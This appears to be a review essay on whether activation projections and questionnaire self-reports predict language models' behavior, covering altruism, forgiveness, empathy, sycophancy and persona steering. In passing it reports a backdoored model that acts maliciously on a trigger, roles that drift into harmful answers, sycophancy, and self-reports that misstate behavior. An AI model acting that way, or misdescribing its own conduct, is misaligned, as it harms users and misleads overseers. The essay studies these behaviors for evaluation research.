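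Sun and Zhang report averages for each type of instruction in each game, but no correlation. The averages show that projections distinguish altruistic prompts from the others, but not whether, among responses to the same prompt, the more generous ones project further. The test was also fairly easy. The paper lists only one set of ten altruism instructions, so the prompts appear to be the ones Sun and Zhang used to build the direction. Although the games were new, a direction computed from the difference between two sets of prompted responses ought to separate responses to those same prompts.

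One of Sun and Zhang's two explanations for this, that the model is selfish by default, fits Qwen's play in the Dictator Game, where it gave away only $15 of its $100. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used Dictator Game prompts that differed by a single word. With no instruction to be generous or selfish, Llama gave away 46.4% of the money. This was already close to an even split, so telling it to be generous raised the share only to 49.1%, while telling it to be selfish lowered it to 22.1%.

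The starting point can't fully explain these results, though. Zhang's group built a steering direction from Llama's Dictator Game responses and applied it to the Trust Game, where Llama invested only 16.4% of its money by default. Adding the direction raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered it to 2.8%. In Qwen, subtracting the altruism direction had weak and erratic effects, and strong negative steering increased the sums offered in the Dictator and Ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang's other explanation, that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, therefore remains plausible for Qwen. The Llama results suggest that it isn't true of every model or every way of building a direction.

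### When ratings and choices disagree

When Sun and Zhang steered the model, they could compare the judge's assessment of a response with what the model chose to do. They repeated the procedure with a forgiveness direction, using situations where another player had behaved badly.

| Direction and game | Steering strength | Judge's rating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, Dictator Game | 0 to 3 | Rises | Average gift rises from $15 to $55 |
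| Altruism, Apology Game | 0 to 5 | Triples | Sum offered rises by half |
| Forgiveness, Trust Game after a betrayal | 0 to 3 | Rises | Less forgiving, often sending around $30 |
| Forgiveness, chance to punish a player | 0 to 3 | Rises | Less forgiving |
| Forgiveness, choice of partner | 0 to 3 | Rises | Less forgiving |

In the Apology Game, responses became less coherent above a strength of about 3, and the model's stated reasoning sometimes no longer matched its decision. This may explain some of the gap between rating and choice. The forgiveness tests are better evidence because they stayed within the range that Sun and Zhang trusted.

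In the Trust Game, the strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and recommended a small payment as a careful first step. The judge rated this as highly forgiving. Without steering, the model was more likely to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and stress what it might gain by investing.

Steering toward forgiveness made the model's choices in the punishment game less forgiving. In that game, the model can pay $5 to make another player lose $15 after that player took more than a fair share. It gets nothing back either way, so expected repayment doesn't affect the choice. The Trust Game is harder to interpret because a small payment may not be unforgiving. The sum a player sends also depends on how much they expect to get back, and people can forgive a bad debtor without lending to them again. Sun and Zhang found partly separate directions for the model's own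 altruism and for the altruism it expects from others, so the two could well move independently.

This matters for projections because steering raises them regardless of what the model chooses. In the three forgiveness games in the table, the projection and the judge's rating would both rise while the choices became less forgiving. A researcher who checked the projection only against the judge's ratings would conclude that it measures forgiveness well.

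A correlation with the choices would show that reversal, but it might not show a split like the one in the Apology Game. Suppose the projection takes the values 1, 2 and 3, the ratings are 20, 40 and 60, and the sums offered are $40, $50 and $60. The ratings triple and the offers rise by half, yet both correlate perfectly with the projection. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the change, so researchers also need to report how much the behavior changes in its own units, here $10 per unit of projection.

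Zhang's group offer a possible reason why a model's wording and choices can differ. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features, which are often easier to interpret. They selected 2,048 features that differed between generous and selfish prompts and looked at which words each one made more likely. Some promoted words about dividing money, such as "split" and "equal" or "zero" and "minimal", while others promoted emotional words such as "hate" and "fun".

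The researchers then replaced the values of selected features with their values under the opposite prompt. Changing the features about dividing money altered how much Llama gave away, but changing the emotional ones had little effect. They also sorted the features by the kind of task in which they were most active. Under the generous prompt, switching the features associated with multistep reasoning to their selfish values cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Switching those associated with quick, intuitive judgments cut it by 1.0 point, and switching a random set cut it by 0.6. So a direction that mainly captured emotional language could match a judge's impression of generosity but poorly predict how much the model gives away.

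A similar difference between manners and outcomes appeared in negotiations. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), steering changed how often a model playing a buyer apologized, expressed gratitude and made requests indirectly, but the rate of agreement and the improvement in price did not differ significantly. Steering may still have affected those outcomes, but its effect on manners was much easier to detect.

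### A direction that passes its test and misranks the prompts

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) built a direction for hostility and tested it by steering the model. The model's average hostility rating rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, so the direction worked by the usual standard.

They also had the model play 25 characters in a simulated town, divided into two groups. Some characters received statements that the other group threatened their safety and resources ("realistic threat"). Others received statements that it threatened their values and traditions ("symbolic threat"). Other conditions included both threats or neither.

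When the researchers projected these statements onto the hostility direction, all the threatening ones scored higher than those denying any threat. Symbolic threat scored highest, at 6.4 standard deviations above no threat, compared with 3.9 for realistic threat. The order was reversed in the characters' behavior over three simulated days. In a regression on hostile actions, the coefficient was 0.33 for realistic threat and 0.16 for symbolic threat, a significant difference (p = 0.026).

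The projections correctly separated threat from no threat but ranked the two threats in the wrong order. They were computed from the statements alone, before any character had met anyone or made a plan, so they may partly reflect how hostile each statement sounds. Someone using projections to choose between two system prompts would face the same problem.

### Forecasting from a system prompt

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool for that purpose. It projects the activation at the last token of a user's system prompt and displays the chatbot's predicted character before the user talks to it. To check the projections, they had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels, and ran them through Llama-3.2-3B. They report R², which is the square of the correlation here:

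| Trait | R² | r |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 | about 0.75 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Each observation is a prompt, and the criterion is the level of the trait that Haiku was asked to write into it. The calculation doesn't use any chatbot behavior. The criterion is constant within each level, so no correlation can be computed there. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts, which somewhat inflates the figures.

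Hallucination shows why the choice of criterion matters. A prompt can ask for false statements, but most hallucinations occur without such a request. A direction that detects the request might therefore miss ordinary hallucinations. The researchers note that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently, which would make the examples used to derive the direction less representative.

The researchers then asked 80 people to design a chatbot and predict its traits. They compared these predictions with the projections and concluded that people had misjudged eleven of the fifteen analyzable traits. But they used the projections as the measure of the chatbot's real behavior, so where people and projections disagreed, the study can't show which was wrong.

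### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis gives a better test of forecasting, because Lu and colleagues measured the projection one turn before the behavior they wanted to predict. The axis is a direction in a model's activations, and a low projection onto it means the model has moved away from its default character as a helpful assistant. To compute it, they had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon. They then subtracted each model's average activation across the roles from its average activation when it behaved normally.

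In the first turn of each test conversation, the model played one of the roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second turn, the user asked something harmful, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack. Ten opening questions for each role gave 2,750 different first turns, and the researchers followed each with 440 harmful questions. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. It had agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 earlier examples.

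The further the first-turn projection was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers in the second turn. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers. These correlations are lower than most of the figures from *Neural Transparency*, but they are with behavior, in text the model had not yet written when the researchers measured the projection.

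Each observation is a first turn, and each role has ten. First turns from the same role probably resemble one another, so the evidence is closer to 275 independent observations than to 2,750. The correlation also pools all the roles, so it doesn't show whether a projection adds information beyond which role the model is playing. Testing that would require comparing the ten first turns within each role.

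A role's position on the axis does not fully predict how often it gives harmful answers. Angel and demon lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Lu's group saw very few harmful answers near the assistant end, so a projection there is reassuring. A projection at the other end indicates that the model is playing another role, which may be harmless.

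A model's position on the axis also depends strongly on the subject of the conversation. In simulated chats, models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, and drifted away when users described emotional problems or asked about the model's inner life. The content of the user's latest message alone predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next projection. A program that read only the user's messages might therefore forecast harmful answers nearly as well as the projection does, and would be a useful baseline for future tests.

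Lu and colleagues also provide causal evidence. They prevented the projection from falling below a typical value, which cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious character, with no loss on four tests of ability. They selected the best settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

### Sycophancy, malice and the influence of length

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compares projections with malice scores in a model fine-tuned to act maliciously only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Larger projections consistently accompany stronger malice, and both measures stay near their baseline without the trigger. But the trigger raises both measures at once, so it could produce most of the relationship by itself. The projections also come from the same responses being scored, so they don't predict the model's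 behavior in advance.

Researchers often cite successful steering as evidence that a direction represents sycophancy or hallucination. Zeng and colleagues steered two chat models along directions for 53 traits and found that these two, along with exaggeration, had some of the largest gains in judge score. Scores barely rose for traits the models already showed. For nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, the average gain was 3.8 points out of 100 in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. High baseline scores left little room for gains on these traits, so a weak relationship between steering and judge scores doesn't mean that the direction is wrong.

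*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests a sycophancy direction in two ways before using it for measurement. It checks whether steering with the direction changes the judge's score for open-ended text, and whether it changes the model's choices between two fixed answers. A direction that changed only the style of the writing would be more likely to fail the test on choices.

The judge's score for sycophancy may depend on the length of the response. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined 1,200 responses from Google's Gemini models and reports Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values. Across all responses, the correlation between length and sycophancy was only 0.18. It was 0.55 for prompts that used pressure from an authority and 0.51 for prompts that proposed something unethical. For prompts that sought praise, it was −0.16, because the most flattering responses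 were short and effusive.

Pooling hid a relationship here, whereas in the previous section's invented example it created one. The study doesn't show whether its judges give long answers higher scores because of their length or whether flattery takes more words. Either way, if the flattering responses used to compute a sycophancy direction are longer than the others, its projections could agree with the judge's scores partly because of length, even within a single type of prompt. Researchers could rule this out by comparing responses of similar length.

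Human checks may not reveal whether response length affects a judge's scores. In a check by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, one person agreed with GPT-4.1-mini about sycophancy in 27 of 30 pairs of responses and another in 28. But these pairs had the same wide gap between scores as those in their check for "evil", and any effect of length would matter most for responses with similar scores.

### Empathy that the directions miss

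A direction that produces a behavior when used for steering can still fail to detect that behavior when something else causes it. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided empathy into three parts: acknowledging someone's feelings, showing an understanding of their situation, and asking about it. They built a direction for each part from supportive and less supportive replies to Reddit posts. A classifier trained on human ratings scored a model's reply from 0 to 2 on each part.

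On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, steering along the direction for acknowledging feelings moved the score and the projection together. Without steering, short persona prompts such as "You are a cynical person" changed the score by as much as 0.74 points but moved the projection by at most 0.055. The projection here is the cosine between the activation and the direction, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The two changes are in different units and can't be compared directly, but steering moved the projection more for a given change in score. On Qwen2.5-7B, even steering moved the projection only slightly, so the comparison is less informative there.

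Together, the three directions accounted for 2.6–3.1% of the squared change in activations that the persona prompts caused, compared with an average of less than 0.1% expected for three random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. A persona prompt also changes vocabulary, tone and much else besides empathy, so the small share doesn't by itself rule out a good correlation between projections and scores. The stronger evidence against a good correlation is that several personas changed the score noticeably with almost no change in the projection.

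Part of the mismatch may come from the method. Ha's group built the directions from activations at the last token of a response, but measured the personas using activations averaged over the whole response. They also built the directions from human replies to posts, which may vary in different ways than a model's replies vary across personas. A direction built from the personas themselves might fit them better, but it would also make the test easier.

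The measured effect of steering also depended heavily on the judge. For the direction meant to increase understanding, the strongest steering raised Mistral's score by 1.36 points when the classifier rated the replies and by 0.15 when GPT-5-mini rated the same ones. GPT-5-mini had already given the unsteered replies an average of 1.75 out of 2, so that average could rise by at most 0.25. A projection would therefore seem to track a large change if compared with the classifier's scores and a small one if compared with GPT-5-mini's.

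### Big Five neurons

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared an internal reading of the Big Five personality traits with generated text. They gave Llama 3 8B each of the 60 statements in a personality questionnaire and asked which trait it describes. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from the model's activations. Then they found the units that responded most to each trait and set them to very high or very low values.

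This intervention switched the probe's answer to a chosen trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. It switched the model's own answer to the chosen trait at most about 50% of the time, and the model often answered extraversion when another trait was the target. The gap is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the probe's answer was changed by altering units in a single layer. Altering one layer had almost no effect on the model's answer, so changing it required altering units throughout the model.

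The results show that an intervention can change a probe's reading of a model's activations far more than it changes the model's answer to the same question. The task was to label a statement with one word, so the results don't show whether Llama behaves like an extravert.

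## Checking questionnaire scores against behavior

Questionnaires take fewer resources than projections and work on models whose activations only the developer can read. But in most studies that check them against behavior, the scores predict it poorly. Models that describe themselves as careful or agreeable often don't act that way, even when the questions concern things chatbots do every day. The main exceptions are questions about one specific behavior, asked in the same conversation as that behavior. In those cases, the questionnaire can influence what the model does next.

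Some of these studies compare different models, while others compare repeated runs of one model or the traits within it, so a failure of questionnaire scores to track behavior means something different in each case.

### Personas change self-reports more than behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave chat models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and sticking to goals. They tested ten open models plus GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four tasks adapted from psychology:

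- **Risk:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards add to its score and bad cards subtract from it.
- **Implicit bias:** the model pairs names from two social groups, such as White and Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad". One-sided pairing counts as bias.
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions, half of them involving invented names or things, and rates its confidence twice. One score compares its confidence with its accuracy, and another compares the two confidence ratings.
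- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it switches sides.

The researchers ran each model through the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, varying the system prompt and how randomly the model chose words. They used regressions to predict behavior from the self-reported traits, then checked whether each relationship was in the direction expected from research on people. For instance, agreeable people tend to conform more, so higher agreeableness scores should predict more sycophancy.

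About 24% of the relationships between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The share was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o. Only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

At the usual threshold, chance alone would make about 5% of the relationships significant, so 24% suggests that self-reports contain some information about behavior. But a user couldn't tell whether a high agreeableness score meant more sycophancy or less without measuring sycophancy directly, which the questionnaire was meant to make unnecessary.

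The test also depended partly on small differences between runs of the same model, so a poor result for a single model doesn't show whether the more agreeable of two models is also the more sycophantic.

Persona prompts produce larger differences. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable or self-regulated, using three styles of prompt from earlier research, and tested whether they could detect the persona from questionnaire scores or from behavior. They used logistic regression, where a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that a persona is active by e^β, and β is the regression coefficient.

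A typical β was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, which multiplies the odds by about 52, and 0.03 for sycophancy, which multiplies them by 1.03. One style of prompt had a significant effect on sycophancy, but the coefficient was never above 0.32. The self-regulation persona raised self-reported self-regulation (β between 2.2 and 2.9) but had no significant effect on risk-taking. It raised self-reported conscientiousness more than self-regulation and lowered agreeableness and openness, so the change in self-reports wasn't specific to the intended trait.

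Other personas do change behavior. In the study by Shah and colleagues, self-reported agreeableness closely tracked how often Llama 3.1 8B endorsed users' opinions in different roles. Their prompts described whole characters instead of listing trait words, and endorsing an opinion is easier than abandoning an answer already given. Both studies use the term sycophancy, but a questionnaire that predicts sycophancy in one task may not predict it in the other.

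Han and colleagues also gave the questionnaires to six small base models and their chat versions. The chat versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their answers also varied less on every scale except agreeableness.

In the chat models, higher self-regulation was associated with higher openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and with lower neuroticism. In the base models, only the associations with conscientiousness and agreeableness were significant. The researchers interpret the chat models' pattern as a sign of a more coherent personality because it mostly matches the pattern in humans. Choosing whichever answer sounds best would produce the same pattern, since high self-regulation, low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits are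 all flattering. The base models did none of the behavioral tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether chat training makes self-reports more accurate.

### Questions written for language models

Questionnaires written for humans may fail on language models because their items cover the wrong things. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about what chatbots do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

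He then used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, and kept 100 items in five groups:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user, structuring answers and showing enthusiasm.
- **Deference:** keeping to the request and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** refusing or being cautious when a request is ambiguous.
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
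- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help.

The scales looked highly reliable by the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the other 15 at 0.965 or higher.

To measure behavior, Contreras collected five responses from each model to each of 20 everyday prompts, or 2,500 in all. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as judges, but none of them rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses. The correlations across the 25 models were:

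| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Ratings from humans and judges correlate at 0.51 on average, which shows that the models differ in ways both can detect. Self-reports barely reflect those differences, with an average correlation with human ratings of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

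Questionnaire scores fail most clearly on guardedness, because that trait has the most reliable human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire score for guardedness was slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's score was about two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above average.

Noise in the ratings doesn't explain these results. After correction for unreliability, the correlations for the four traits other than verbosity range from −0.18 to 0.26. The correlation for verbosity rises from 0.40 to 0.71, but it is uncertain. The interval around the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

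Self-reported verbosity correlates only 0.12 with the number of words in a response, so it doesn't seem to reflect length. Its correlation with offers of further help is 0.35, with an interval that only just excludes zero. If the scale works, it probably identifies models that add things nobody requested rather than models that write long responses.

The choice of behavioral prompts could still matter. On the four prompts meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation with human ratings was 0.35 instead of −0.14. On the four meant to bring out responsiveness, it was −0.42. Each model had only six to nine human ratings on these small sets, so neither result is reliable.

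Question format also mattered. In 60 of the 300 items, the model read about a situation and chose one of four responses. Scores on these items were unrelated to scores on the agreement items about the same behaviors, with an average correlation of −0.07. Two questionnaires that rank models in unrelated ways on the same behavior can't both be accurate.

An earlier version of the study reported a positive correlation for guardedness. The correlation came from a scoring error in which Contreras averaged items that ran in opposite directions without reverse-scoring any of them, and it disappeared when he corrected the scores.

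### Why self-reports match judges on responsiveness

On responsiveness, self-reports correlate 0.53 with the judges' scores but only 0.18 with human ratings. Part of the gap probably comes from noise, because the judges rated all 2,500 responses and people rated only 300. But correcting for unreliability raises the correlation with human ratings to only 0.26.

Surface features of the responses don't explain the agreement between self-reports and judges on responsiveness. When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation rose to 0.67. The judges do seem to reward length when they rate verbosity, where their scores correlate 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

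He favors the explanation that models learn a similar standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model trained closer to that standard would describe itself in those terms and write responses that judges score highly. People may have a different idea of what makes a response helpful. The responsiveness scale is especially susceptible to this effect because it works much like a general "good assistant" score, with items from 11 of the 12 subjects the questionnaire covers.

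He tested this by assuming the opposite, that one trait underlies all three measures. Write a, b and c for the correlations of that trait with self-reports, judge scores and human ratings. If the trait is all they have in common, the three measures should correlate as follows:

- self-reports and judges: ab
- humans and judges: bc
- self-reports and humans: ac

Multiplying the top two correlations gives ab²c, which can't be larger than ac because b is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and humans should therefore be at least the product of the other two, which is 0.32 before rounding.

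The observed correlation is 0.18, which suggests that self-reports and judges share a standard that human ratings lack. That explanation is plausible, but 25 models aren't enough to rule out a single trait, because the interval for the shortfall (−0.36 to 0.07) includes zero.

### Comparing answers with the probability of responses

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked which traits are strongest within a given model. They gave eight open models two Big Five questionnaires and two questionnaires about basic values such as security and achievement. They then calculated how likely each model was to write responses that express each trait or value.

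The responses came from an existing dataset of 104 real questions, each with five prepared responses. In the study that produced the dataset, 681 people had rated how closely responses resembled their own thinking and had filled in short questionnaires. If agreeable people tended to identify with a response, the dataset links it to agreeableness. For each trait c, Song's group averaged the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a response, over the set R_c of linked responses:

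score(c) = (1/|R_c|) · Σ log P(response | question)

A model with a higher score for agreeableness than for openness is more likely to write the agreeable responses. The researchers ranked the traits by this score and compared the order with the one from the questionnaires. They used Spearman correlations, averaged over the eight models:

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| One questionnaire with another | 0.74 | 0.77 |
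| Longer questionnaire with response probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shorter questionnaire with response probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires mostly agree with each other, but neither agrees much with the response probabilities. The averages are more informative than the results for single models, because two random rankings of five traits have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, 45% of the time. The −0.80 for Gemma 3 27B and the 0.90 for Qwen 2.5 72B on the shorter Big Five questionnaire could easily be due to chance.

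The probability score has weaknesses as a measure of behavior, because the models didn't write the responses. A response's probability also depends on its subject, wording and length. The formula doesn't adjust for length, so a trait could score low just because its responses are long. To check that the responses were plausible, the researchers ranked five prepared responses to a question together with ten that the model had written. The most probable prepared response typically came fourth.

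Song and colleagues also examined whether a model treats items about the same trait alike. On the 44-item Big Five questionnaire, an item's trait explained 15–79% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with about 9% expected with random trait labels. It explained only 1–4% of the variation in the response probabilities, close to the 3% expected with random labels.

The researchers think the questionnaire's wording reveals which trait each item measures. A model that recognizes several items as being about kindness can give them all the same answer, whereas a real question about a family dispute contains fewer clues. The low figure for the responses means that consistent questionnaire answers aren't good evidence of consistent behavior. The models may still have general tendencies, because differences in subject and wording could hide them.

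Personas had an effect here similar to the one in *The Personality Illusion*. When the models played elderly or right-wing people, their questionnaire answers moved toward those of the real groups, but their response probabilities changed inconsistently.

### Turning questionnaire statements into situations

Building the behavioral test from the questionnaire also makes the comparison fairer. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* describes a set of 2,262 scenarios made this way. The researchers turned statements from human questionnaires into statements about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that upset people do so. They then wrote scenarios in which one course of action followed the recommendation and another went against it.

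Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the statements. They also responded to each scenario 20 times, advising the user in their own words, with an instruction to commit to one course of action. Gemini 3 Flash then matched each piece of advice to an action. This is easier than rating a trait, and Gemini's choices agreed with the researchers' in all 100 cases the researchers checked.

The comparison used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of human annotators chose the same action, to avoid cases with an obviously right answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked in behavior on each of the four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

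The questionnaire's failure to rank the models by behavior is the stronger evidence. A rating of 4 out of 7 isn't equivalent to choosing the impulsive action half the time, and different scenarios could lead every model to choose it more or less often. The order of the models depends much less on how ratings correspond to rates of impulsive choices.

*Your LLM, Your Style* reports the opposite mismatch for negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. Models often scored higher on this trait in self-reports than when choosing between two reasonable actions. The gap between self-reports and behavior averaged 47.5 percentage points, the largest for any trait in the paper. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by assuming that they always understate a model's impulsiveness.

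The behavior in that study was fairly stable. When the researchers split the scenarios for one kind of task in half, a model's results on the two halves correlated 0.93 on average, so noise in the behavioral test explains little of the gap between questionnaire scores and behavior. But the size of the gap doesn't show whether a questionnaire ranks models correctly, since the ranking would still be perfect if every model's score were 20 points too high.

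### Asking about one specific behavior

Most of these studies used broad questions, and all of them kept the questionnaire and the behavior in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues varied both in their study of 11 chat models, which tested attitudes to honesty and used the same four tasks as *The Personality Illusion*.

Their specific questions came from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which social psychologists use to predict what people will do. The theory treats the intention to do a particular thing as the closest predictor of doing it. Intention depends on a person's attitude to the behavior, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. A Big Five questionnaire might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the corresponding intention question asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game.

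The design crossed three choices, which gave eight combinations:

- Big Five questions or specific ones
- the same conversation or separate ones
- variation from the model's settings and system prompt, or from 30 character descriptions

For each task, the specific questions came in two versions, each covering a different policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. A positive correlation across a model's runs means that the model tended to follow a policy more closely in runs where it endorsed that policy more strongly.

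| Task | Specific question | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about behavior, even within one conversation. For honesty, sycophancy and the card game, the most predictive trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 tests, three were statistically significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

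Specific questions tracked behavior much better, but mainly in the same conversation. In separate conversations, honesty was the only task with a clearly positive correlation. Across all tasks combined, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation when the questions moved to a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

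Character descriptions usually made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but they didn't restore a clearly positive correlation with behavior in any model where it had failed. For honesty, the correlation in separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

### A shared cause or an answer still in the conversation

A self-report can match behavior because both have the same cause. For instance, training might make a model tend to defer to users, which would affect both its answers about deference and its behavior. Harmful fine-tuning could also be a shared cause if it changes both self-description and behavior. If they share a cause, moving the questionnaire to another conversation should make little difference.

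Questionnaire scores can also match behavior because the questionnaire is still in the conversation. If the conversation contains answers in favor of deferring to others, deferential behavior is a natural continuation. If this causes the match, removing the questionnaire before testing behavior should remove the correlation.

The sycophancy results fit this explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched runs in which the questionnaire and the task either shared a conversation or didn't. Between the two arrangements, self-reports correlated 0.59, so they were fairly stable, but sycophantic behavior correlated −0.02. The correlation between self-reports and behavior therefore disappeared mainly because the behavior changed. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation for behavior was −0.96, so runs with more sycophancy in one arrangement tended to have less in the other.

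The honesty results look more like the effect of a shared cause. Self-reports correlated 0.81 between the two arrangements, and behavior correlated 0.45. The researchers treat this result as provisional because the two honesty policies weren't true opposites and they couldn't run one of their main checks on it. The separate conversations also used matching settings and system prompts, so the shared cause could be something in the prompt rather than a lasting feature of the model.

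The design doesn't separate the effect of the model's answers from that of the questions, which describe a policy before the model has answered anything. A researcher could separate them by replacing the answers in the conversation with their opposites. If the behavior followed the edited answers, the model would be staying consistent with the text in its context. If the behavior didn't change, the questions or a shared cause of the answers and the behavior would be a better explanation.

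The negative correlation for implicit bias is harder to interpret. The researchers compare it to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and end up showing it anyway. But their scoring could produce a negative correlation without any such effect, because it reverses the sign of the behavior score depending on which policy the questions describe.

Suppose a model always has a bias score of 0.5, and it rates its intention to be unbiased at 5 and its intention to follow intuition at 2. Its bias counts against the first intention and in favor of the second, so the matching behavior scores are −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between intention and behavior is then −1, even though the bias never changed. A negative correlation can therefore arise because a model endorses being unbiased but is biased anyway, even if stronger intentions don't go with more bias.

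### The comparison with people

A common reply to these findings is that broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research showing that people's personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior, while their intentions correlate at about 0.47. If so, the Big Five's failure to predict language models' behavior might be a weakness of the questionnaire rather than of the models' self-reports.

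The reply is partly right. If the true correlation were 0.20, a study of 25 models would have about a 16% chance of finding it statistically significant. An 80% chance would require about 194 models. Small studies that find no significant relationship therefore can't show that the Big Five works worse for models than for people.

But the reply applies to single acts, and some of these studies average many. Averaging helps because influences specific to one situation partly cancel out. If a trait correlates r with each act, and the acts correlate ρ with one another, its correlation with the average of k acts is

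r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a questionnaire score has a correlation of r = 0.20 with a single act, and the acts have an average correlation of ρ = 0.15 with one another, the score's expected correlation with the average of 20 acts is 0.46. Contreras averaged behavior over 20 prompts and asked about chatbot behavior instead of broad human traits, yet the questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* used even narrower advice statements and based each scenario directly on one of them, but the statements also predicted behavior poorly.

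Even when the questions are specific, self-reports don't consistently track behavior. People in studies of intentions often answer the questions well before they act, so the closer comparison is to measure a model's answers and behavior in separate conversations. The correlations were then 0.53 for honesty, −0.07 for sycophancy and 0.12 for the card game. The average of 0.40 that Kocielnik's team describes as matching the human level comes from measuring both in the same conversation.

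That average of 0.40 also isn't directly comparable to the human figures, because it describes differences between runs of one model rather than differences between people. A closer human comparison would be whether a person's intentions and behavior change together from day to day. Kocielnik and colleagues report that self-reports and behavior vary together across models, and they suggest using questionnaires to choose between models. But they tested only 11 models, and across the 25 in the study by Contreras, self-reports ranked behavior barely better than chance. Anyone choosing a model for its caution, for example, should test how cautiously it behaves.

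## Checking projections against a model's ratings of itself

Questionnaire scores track behavior poorly, but their agreement with projections can still be informative. If researchers obtain the two measures independently and the results match, both probably reflect something real in the model, even if it is only how the model describes itself. This reasoning fails when one measure is built from the other, because the two will then match whether or not either is right. Several studies that report agreement have this kind of link, which is easy to miss.

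### Directions fitted to questionnaire answers

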